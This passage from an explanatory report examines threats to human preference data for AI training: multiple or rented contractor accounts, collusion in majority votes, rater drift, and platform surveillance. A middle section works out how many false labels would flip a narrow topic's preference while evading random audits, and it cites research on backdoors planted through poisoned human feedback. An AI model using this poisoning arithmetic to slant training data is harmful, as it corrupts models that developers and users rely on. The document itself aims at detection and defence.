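But a vendor may struggle to tell the two apart. Mugo's 40 accounts could have belonged to 40 careful workers, or three people could have been running all of them. A manager could also have given the whole team the same answers to save time, without caring what the model learned from them. Software that scores people by how often they agree would then rate the team highly, as with Ben and Carla, who shared a mistaken rule. And someone who did want to influence a model could buy accounts in the same market.

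### Why a platform needs someone to vouch for identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this problem and showed why it is hard to solve. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. These networks keep copies on several machines in case one fails or its owner is dishonest, but the copies offer no protection if those machines are really one machine under several names.

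Douceur concludes that participants cannot reliably tell whether two identities belong to different participants unless they trust a central authority to vouch for identities. Without one, two participants can directly prove they are different only by doing something neither could have done alone. For example, a network could give every identity a puzzle that takes most of a computer's power to solve.

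The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a more powerful one can solve several in the same time. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant, the attacker can present at least ρ identities. Tests for people have the same problem. If a test allows an hour so that slow but competent candidates can finish, someone who needs only 15 minutes can take it four times and appear to be four people.

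Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can finish with one identity, reuse the same resources for the next, and so on indefinitely. A vendor that recruits all year across many time zones can't test everyone at once.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help much either. If a newcomer needs recommendations from three accepted accounts, anyone who already controls three can recommend as many more as they like. Requiring ten recommendations would make it harder for honest newcomers to join, and a group with ten accounts would still get through.

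A data vendor is better placed to check identities than the computers in Douceur's argument, because it is a central organisation and can ask to see a passport. His argument shows only that the vendor has to rely on an authority somewhere. He warns that designers can rely on one without realising it. For instance, a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever hands out the addresses, and an unrelated change to that system could undermine the network's security. Similarly, a platform that accepts one account per phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can have, although that isn't their job.

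Later researchers found no easy solution. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach. About half either recommended certification by a trusted authority or described the problem without solving it.

Certification also can't show who is using an account, which matters a great deal on Outlier. A passport can show that an account's owner exists and doesn't own any of the other accounts. But even if a government certified every owner perfectly and nobody could register 40 times, someone could still rent accounts from 40 real people.

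### Why cheap new names hurt honest newcomers

When people can easily replace their accounts, everyone who joins is worse off. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a game in which many players repeatedly meet at random and can cooperate or cheat. Players eventually leave, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names whenever they want.

In this game, a player with no record could be an honest beginner or a cheat who has just discarded a bad name. If established players treated newcomers well, cheats would change their names after every betrayal. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built up a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation.

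In the earlier example of AI-written work, a cheat made $470 more than an honest contributor before reviewers caught him. Suppose the vendor now checks everything newcomers submit during their first 50 hours, so that they gain nothing by cheating, and pays them $10 an hour less during that period to cover the cost. A cheat who had to start again would lose $500 before he could make another $470, so he would do better to stay honest. But every honest newcomer also loses $500. If 95 out of 100 newcomers are honest, they lose $47,500 in total because the vendor can't recognise the other five.

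Upwork's newcomers had trouble finding work because clients could not judge their ability. Here the vendor has a reason to treat newcomers badly even if it knows nearly all of them are capable.

Dues work properly as a defence only when a reputation can't be transferred, because the buyer of an established account gets a record that somebody else earned. If accounts with the 50 hours already completed really sold for $70, a cheat could replace his for much less than the $470 he made from the last one. The price would probably rise with the dues, since a seller would want something for 50 hours of badly paid work.

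Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees. A newcomer who has paid $500 to join has something to lose, so the vendor can treat her well from the start. But a fee keeps out people who would earn too little to justify it, and $500 is much harder to afford in Nairobi than in San Francisco.

### What several accounts can do to tests and votes

Extra accounts make a qualification test easier to pass by luck. On the ten-question quiz described earlier, someone who guesses the answers to yes/no questions has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. If p is the chance of passing with one account, the chance of passing with at least one of k accounts is

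P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If someone guessing has a 5.5% chance of passing the quiz with one account, the chance of passing with at least one of ten accounts is 1 − 0.945^10, or about 43%. With 40 accounts it is about 90%. Doubling the quiz to 20 questions and keeping the 80% pass mark would lower the chance for ten accounts to about 6%, roughly the same as for one account on the original quiz.

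Hidden test questions would soon catch someone who keeps guessing, but not someone who is good at the work. A person with ten accounts who is right 90% of the time would pass the ten-question quiz on about nine of them and keep those accounts in good standing. The quiz measures only whether the person behind an account is competent.

Vendors can also collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. Suppose that 10% of accounts collude and the vendor assigns three accounts to each item at random. The colluders have a majority if they hold two of the three places or all three:

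3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The colluders control 2.8% of the items, compared with 10% if a single account judged each one. With five accounts per item, they control about 0.9%. Voting is therefore a fairly good defence as long as colluders are rare and the vendor decides which accounts judge each item. If colluders held 30% of the places, because they worked more hours or the subject attracted few other raters, they would have a majority on more than a fifth of the items.

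Colluders can also tip a close vote without having a majority. If 70% of honest raters prefer response A, a majority of three honest raters will choose B about 22% of the time. If a tenth of the accounts always vote for B, that rises to about 31%. The 2.8% figure therefore underestimates the colluders' influence on questions where honest people disagree.

That influence is greatest when the labels concern one narrow topic. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference labels, and 500 of them are about the same topic. Honest raters prefer A on that topic 70% of the time. If colluders replace 143 of the 500 labels with votes for B, A gets 70% of the remaining 357 honest labels, or just under 250. B gets the other 107 plus the 143 false ones, or just over 250, so B now has the majority.

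In general, if honest raters prefer A with probability q, the share of labels that colluders must replace is anything above

1 − 1 / (2q)

For a 70% preference this is 28.6%, and for a 60% preference it is 16.7%. The 143 false labels are a large share of the topic's labels but 0.14% of the whole dataset. A developer checking 1,000 labels chosen at random from all 100,000 would expect to find one or two of the false ones, which would look like ordinary mistakes.

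A check within each topic would be much more useful. If raters the developer trusted judged 100 of the 500 comparisons again, they would favour A in about 70, while the dataset would show an even split, and that gap is too large to be chance. But the developer would need to repeat this for every topic it cared about, and trusted raters are expensive. It could instead limit each account to 20 labels per topic, so that 143 false labels would require eight accounts. This would be a real obstacle only if eight accounts normally belonged to eight different people.

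Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that a small share of deliberately false labels can damage a reward model, though the damage does not always carry over to the finished language model. Newer research on other kinds of training data has also found that small amounts of poisoned data can be enough to cause harm.

### xz Utils: two years of useful work, then a back door

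A cheat who wants quick money has little reason to spend years earning trust, but someone with a bigger aim may do so, as the xz Utils case of 2024 showed. One unpaid volunteer had for years maintained xz Utils, a free data compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful improvements. Several other accounts complained that the maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Many security researchers suspect that whoever was behind Jia Tan also ran those accounts.

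Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, two releases of xz Utils contained a hidden back door that could have given intruders control of many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March, before most Linux users had received either version. He was investigating why remote logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual.

Until then, Jia Tan would have looked excellent by almost any measure that a platform uses. The account had a long record of accepted work and the approval of the person who knew the project best. It had also paid what Friedman and Resnick call dues, but these deter people only when a betrayal is worth less to them than the effort of building a new reputation. Access to servers around the world may be worth far more than two years of a programmer's time.

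Freund noticed a slowdown he could measure, and other programmers could then examine the code to see what it did. A contributor who judged honestly for two years and then slanted 143 labels would cause no slowdown, and each of those labels could pass for a sincere opinion. A vendor should therefore keep checking its most trusted contributors.

An identity check might not have stopped Jia Tan, but it would have given investigators a lead. Open-source projects have traditionally accepted good work from anyone, under any name. AI data vendors, however, check contributors' identities, and some contributors now object to how extensive the checks are.

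### The price of stronger identity checks

To detect account renting, a vendor has to check identity more than once, because renting begins after sign-up. According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), contributors may have to supply selfies, recordings and pictures of their identity documents when they join and "at regular intervals thereafter". Scale and its service providers, such as the verification company Persona, can use the images to measure a contributor's face. Scale may keep the resulting data for up to two years after the contributor last uses the platform.

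On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, with two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that more than 900,000 people work on Outlier. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) explains that each complaint is on behalf of one of them. All five allege that Scale tracks people with advertising and analytics tools while they work, puts them through repeated face checks, and ignores requests for copies of their data.

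EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes the French complaint, which alleges that an analytics tool recorded cursor movements and typing and contacted its server every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who worked with noyb found that such records could be turned into a video of an entire work session. The complaints mention as many as 19 trackers. Four workers asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none of them got an answer.

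Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices, requires contributors' consent, and uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. Some projects also use a tool that records the screen, but Scale said contributors turn it on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

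Scale's defence is strongest on the repeated face checks. The account trade is real, though its size is unknown, and a check at sign-up can't detect an owner who later hands the account to someone else. The workers' complaint that Scale repeated the checks without explaining why is still reasonable. Scale could explain that it repeats the checks to detect rented accounts without revealing when the next one will be.

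Fraud prevention is a much weaker reason for sending information about people's work to advertising companies. noyb alleges that trackers passed details to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, but Scale can check who is typing without telling those companies which page a contributor has open. Records of typing and mouse movements are harder to judge. A sudden change in how someone types could suggest that an account has a new user, which would justify keeping a limited record for this purpose, but not necessarily one that can replay the whole session. Scale also has no obvious anti-fraud reason to leave a request for data unanswered, because it could withhold details that would expose its methods and send the rest.

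Consent raises a further legal difficulty. Scale's policy gives its "legitimate interest" in reducing fraud as the legal basis for verifying identities. Under the GDPR, a company that uses biometric data to identify someone also needs a specific exception, such as the person's explicit consent, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Scale may obtain that consent separately, but consent must be freely given, and someone who would lose her income by refusing may have little choice. The policy offers an alternative to the face check only "under certain circumstances", so a regulator would probably want to know how many people can use it.

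Screen recording raises a similar problem. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an August 2026 notice in which Scale says it does not rely on GDPR consent for this monitoring. The tool captures the screen about once a minute on projects that use it. Contributors who refuse can't do paid work on those projects, but they can work on others. If software detects a violation, Scale can suspend the account or withhold pay, in severe cases after a single image.

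Stricter checks will also stop some honest people, besides the contractors Scale has already banned by mistake. If a face check wrongly failed one genuine contributor in 1,000, a single round covering 900,000 people would lock out 900 of them. People with poor cameras, or whose appearance has changed since their passport photo was taken, would be at greater risk.

Friedman and Resnick suggested a way to limit registrations with less surveillance. An authority could give each person one free pseudonym that they could never replace, and use encryption so that it did not know which pseudonym belonged to whom. A vendor could then ban a cheat permanently without keeping a copy of his passport. This would prevent one person from registering 40 times, but it would not prevent renting, because an owner could rent out her pseudonym as easily as her account.

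Scale could also reduce the demand for rented accounts by paying the same rate for the same work in every country, or by letting Kenyans join under their own names. Either change would remove most of the reason for a Kenyan mathematician to work on an Italian account. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, shut down in Kenya in March 2024, which left experienced workers there with fewer legitimate ways to do the same job. Scale has a reason not to offer equal pay, since it would either raise the company's costs or lower what it pays Europeans and Americans. Equal pay also wouldn't deter a buyer who wants to influence a model and doesn't care about the wages. But with fewer people renting accounts to earn a living, that buyer's accounts would be easier to find.

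## PRISM and repeated ratings: judgements that change over time

Contributors may no longer judge as they did when they passed the entry test. An identity check won't detect this, because it only confirms that the person using an account is the one who opened it. Exam boards have worried about the same problem for decades, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on the day the examiner read the essay.

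### How exam markers drift

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished rater drift, in which raters gradually depart from the agreed criteria during a scoring session, from scale instability, in which they apply the criteria differently in different sessions. Later researchers often use "drift" for both.

An examiner can become harsher or more lenient. She can also keep the same average but use the scale differently, for example by avoiding the top and bottom marks. Or she can change her criteria, rewarding good arguments at first and good spelling later. A change of criteria is the hardest to notice, because the average and spread of her marks may stay the same while different students do well.

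Rater drift can have a tiny effect on students' scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes research by three of the company's staff on a test used in several American states from 2016 to 2018. They compared raters' scores with experts' scores on benchmark answers, which work much like gold questions. Scoring in mathematics was fairly stable. Raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. Over the three years, drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points wide.

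That is a net effect, so larger changes in individual raters could have cancelled out. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it difficult, though not impossible, to predict one year's behaviour from the last. This is a problem for reputation scores, which are meant to make that kind of prediction.

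### A model with changing severity

Exam researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model to separate a student's ability from the severity of whoever marked the work. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives a version with a term for time. It can be rearranged as

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = 1.7 × (θ − β_task − β_rater − β_time − d_k)

P(k) is the chance of getting score k, and θ is the student's ability. The three β terms are the difficulty of the task, the rater's usual severity and the average change in all raters' severity in that period. The last term, d_k, is the difficulty of moving up from score k − 1 to score k, and 1.7 is a scaling constant.

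An essay on the border between a 3 and a 4, for which the terms in brackets add up to zero, is equally likely to get either score. If raters become harsher by 0.5 during the week, the odds of a 4 against a 3 fall to e^(−0.85), or about 0.43. Of the borderline essays that get one of these two scores, only 30% then get the 4.

A single time term can't reveal that one rater has become harsher while another has become more lenient by the same amount. Other versions therefore estimate each rater's severity separately for each period. Uto also assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's:

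β(rater, today) ~ Normal(β(rater, yesterday), σ_rater)

The standard deviation, σ_rater, is small for a steady rater and large for one who drifts. Uto tested the model on ten raters who marked 134 essays over four days, in random order so that no rater got all the weak essays on the last day. One rater's severity changed noticeably from day to day, three shifted during the first two or three days, and the other six were fairly steady. Uto also told three extra raters to change their severity, and the model correctly identified them.

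Changes in severity matter when contributors score responses against a rubric, but they cancel out in preference labels. A rater who becomes half a point harsher takes half a point off both responses in a pair, so the difference between them stays the same.

A change in a rater's criteria does not cancel out. In the earlier landlord example, a correct deadline was worth 1 point and a friendly tone 0.6, so a rater would choose the correct but cold response over the friendly but wrong one 60% of the time. If those two values gradually swapped, she would choose the correct response only 40% of the time, and no falling average mark would reveal the change.

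### Repeated ratings in PRISM

To measure drift, researchers need people to judge the same thing more than once, and few AI datasets record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one that does. In late 2023, the team asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones. They collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a code for the rater.

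Participants wrote an opening message and rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software converted each rating to a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each turn. Kirk and colleagues wanted participants' own opinions, so they gave no guidelines on what made a response good.

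Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They identified similar prompts using a program that assigns similar numbers to text with similar meanings. In 136 (20%) of the 683 pairs of ratings they found, the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

Many of these pairs are weak evidence of inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 had the same prompt and exactly the same response. In 44 of those, the response also came from the same model. The scores in these 44 cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories.

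| Likely explanation | Cases | Example of what the person rated | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A response agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

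Only one case in 44 seemed to involve a real preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues saw mixed feelings in it rather than a change of mind. They based the categories on their own reading of each exchange, and acknowledge that having no opinion can look the same as having a very unstable one. A simpler explanation for some of the differences is that people rated opening responses beside those of other models, so a plain greeting might have scored higher next to three bad responses than next to three good ones.

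### Inconsistency is not yet drift

PRISM participants took about 70 minutes on average to finish the task, so most repeated ratings were probably minutes apart. Some may have been given side by side, since both responses in later turns came from the same model. The 44 cases are therefore evidence of noisy ratings, but not of judgements that changed over months.

A rater can be inconsistent without drifting. Someone who chooses response A 80% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), however far apart the occasions are. She has drifted only if the 80% has changed. A researcher could detect drift by checking whether judgements made months apart disagree more often than those made on the same day, or whether most of the changes go in one direction.

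*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later. Each person was shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The high agreement suggests that broad principles are fairly stable, but the test was easy because people may readily agree with their own words. Participants rated new conversations, not their old ones, so the study can't show whether their ratings had drifted.

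PRISM shows how much noise to expect when people judge the same things twice. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the one they rated highest was also ranked first only 68.8% of the time. A vendor that asked people to rate some responses and then rank them a year later might find a different favourite in about 31% of cases, even if nobody's judgement had changed.

### What removing inconsistent raters did

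Ghafouri and colleagues found a larger effect in another dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. They conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise that averages out.

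This result doesn't measure change over time either, because the raters never saw the same PluriHarms prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for similar prompts, such as two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from the scale. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. The worker who marked almost every website as suitable for children would also have passed a consistency test. A vendor that removed inconsistent raters might therefore unintentionally select strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

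### A hypothesis about raters under stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one possible cause of drift: people who label under prolonged stress may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and delay practical advice. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but report no results. Evidence that this kind of work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little about people who compare chatbot responses.

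Their argument about what would happen next is sound if the shift exists. If a fraction f of labels come from raters under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, then

observed share = usual share + f × δ

If 20% of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, a response that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%. The reward model then learns to score it 0.12 higher than its rival. Collecting more labels would not correct this, as with other one-sided errors. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers only as an illustration, and nobody knows the real values.

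They make five predictions. One is that raters' preference for comforting responses grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only someone with a vendor's records could test this. Another is that models trained on these raters' labels would be especially comforting when answering prompts about grief or loneliness, but not when answering factual questions.

The planned pilot study would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of Tulu 3, a publicly available model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that the pilot could show whether the proposed measures of comforting language work, but not whether stressed people had influenced anything, because another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training.

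A vendor could test this much better with records it probably already has. It could check whether each rater's choices change during a long shift, or after weeks of distressing prompts, while allowing for changes in the topics, the models and the instructions. If the raters' choices didn't change, that would count against the hypothesis.

### How a lifetime score hides drift

Even a large change in someone's work may barely affect a score that covers their whole career. Consider a contributor who completed 10,000 tasks with 98% accepted, then 500 more with only 60% accepted. Her lifetime rate is

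(9,800 + 300) / 10,500 = 96.2%

She is still above a 95% threshold, although reviewers have rejected 200 of her last 500 tasks. At this rejection rate, her score would fall below 95% only after 858 tasks. Someone with the same acceptance rate over only 1,000 earlier tasks would fall below it after 86. The score therefore changes most slowly for the people a vendor trusts most, and the vendor may also check their work least.

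Mechanical Turk's lifetime approval rate had this weakness. Upwork's Job Success Score has it to a lesser degree, since the displayed figure can cover up to 24 months.

### Why drift is harder to detect in preferences

Regular gold questions can reveal a decline more quickly, as long as they have clear answers. With 25 questions, a drop from 90% to 75% correct is 2.5 standard deviations, because the score of a rater who stays at 90% has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 25), or 6 percentage points.

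For a preference task, the vendor may have only the rate at which the rater agrees with other people. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Results vary more from one batch to the next at 73% than at 90%, so the same 15-point drop is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of questions at which a drop reaches 2.5 standard deviations is

n = 2.5² × p × (1 − p) / drop²

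where p is the usual rate. This gives 25 questions for a rater who starts at 90%, but about 55 for one who starts at 73%. Halving the size of the drop multiplies both numbers by four, so about 220 comparisons would be needed to detect a fall from 73% to 65.5%.

Even these numbers are optimistic. A vendor with 25 gold questions might investigate anyone who gets at least seven wrong. About 1% of steady raters with 90% accuracy would get that many wrong by chance, or about ten false alarms per round among 1,000 raters. But only 44% of raters whose accuracy had dropped to 75% would get that many wrong. The vendor would miss more than half of them in any one round and about 18% of them three times in a row.

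### Recent scores, old items and recalibration

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to recent work. After each task, a vendor could calculate the new score as 99% of the old score plus 1% of the latest result, counting an accepted task as 100 and a rejected one as 0. The contributor who fell from 98% to 60% would then drop below 95% after about nine tasks on average, instead of 858.

However, bad luck can also lower the score. A steady contributor with 96% of her work accepted would spend roughly a quarter of her time below the threshold. The score can also fall because someone has moved to harder tasks. A low recent score would therefore make more sense as a reason to review someone's work than as a reason to remove them automatically.

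Another option is to mix in comparisons that the rater judged months ago. This needs no answer key, so it works even for matters of taste. If she changes her choice on 30 of 150 old items, the vendor can check which way the changes go. Random changes should split about evenly between, say, switches to the friendlier response and switches to the more accurate one. A split of 22 to 8 would be more than 2.5 standard deviations from even, which is good evidence that her criteria have shifted.

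The vendor shouldn't assume that her earlier choice was the right one. A rater who has learned more about tenancy law may now notice a wrong deadline that she missed in January. She may also remember an old item and repeat her answer. Rewording the items would make this less likely, but the new wording could itself change her ratings. In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points because of wording alone.

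Exam boards also hold recalibration sessions, in which raters review sample answers and discuss the standard. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied a related approach during the marking of an exam essay. They estimated raters' severity in five successive periods and gave the results to the leader of each table, who passed them on to the raters. The raters' severity drifted towards the average.

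An exam board would usually welcome this, since marks would depend less on who gave them. A developer that wants raters to stand in for its own staff would welcome it too, but one collecting the public's opinions would not. The latter could still use the sessions to remind people how the task works, without telling them which response to prefer.

*Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* mentions three things an exam organisation might do about inaccurate marking: take action on the students' scores, retrain the rater or end the rater's employment. A data vendor that finds drift and retrains or dismisses the rater still has to decide which of her old labels to replace. If it checks her once a month and she labels 30 comparisons a day for 20 days, as many as 600 labels could be suspect even if it catches the drift at the next check.

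### When the guidelines change and the rater doesn't

A rater can appear to drift because the instructions have changed. Suppose a developer asks for thorough responses in January and short ones in June. A rater who missed the update keeps choosing thorough responses, so her accuracy on the new gold questions falls sharply even though her judgement hasn't changed. A colleague who read the update also appears to have drifted when the vendor shows him old items, because he reverses many of his earlier choices.

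The vendor can tell these cases apart only if it records which version of the guidelines applied to each label. It can then show the rater the new guidelines and test her again. It also has to update the answers to its old gold questions, or it will penalise raters who follow the new guidelines.

Better models can create the same false impression. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose the better of two responses 73% of the time when its score is one point higher, but only 62% of the time when the gap is half a point. If a new model produces responses that are more similar in quality, agreement will fall even if every rater judges as before.

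### When a whole team drifts together

Agreement between raters can also stay the same while everyone's judgement changes. Suppose that all the raters on a team make the shift described earlier, from valuing the correct deadline most to valuing a friendly tone most. Each of them used to choose the correct but cold response 60% of the time and now chooses it 40% of the time. If they judge independently, the chance that two of them agree was

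0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

and is now 0.4² + 0.6², which is also 52%. The majority has switched to the wrong answer, but an agreement check shows no change at all.

This could happen if a team shares a supervisor, a misleading example or a stressful project. A recalibration session could spread the problem if the person leading it had drifted too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing the reward model on more of the same team's labels would not help either.

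A vendor could make a better check by adapting exam boards' use of benchmark answers. It could set aside a few hundred comparisons, record the team's choices at the start, and mix some of the comparisons into ordinary work every few months. If the share choosing the correct but cold response fell from 60% to 40%, a few hundred judgements would make the change obvious, even though agreement had stayed at 52%. The vendor could then ask people outside the team to judge the same items. If they still preferred the correct response, the team had probably drifted. If their preferences had shifted in the same direction, the vendor would need someone to check the deadline.
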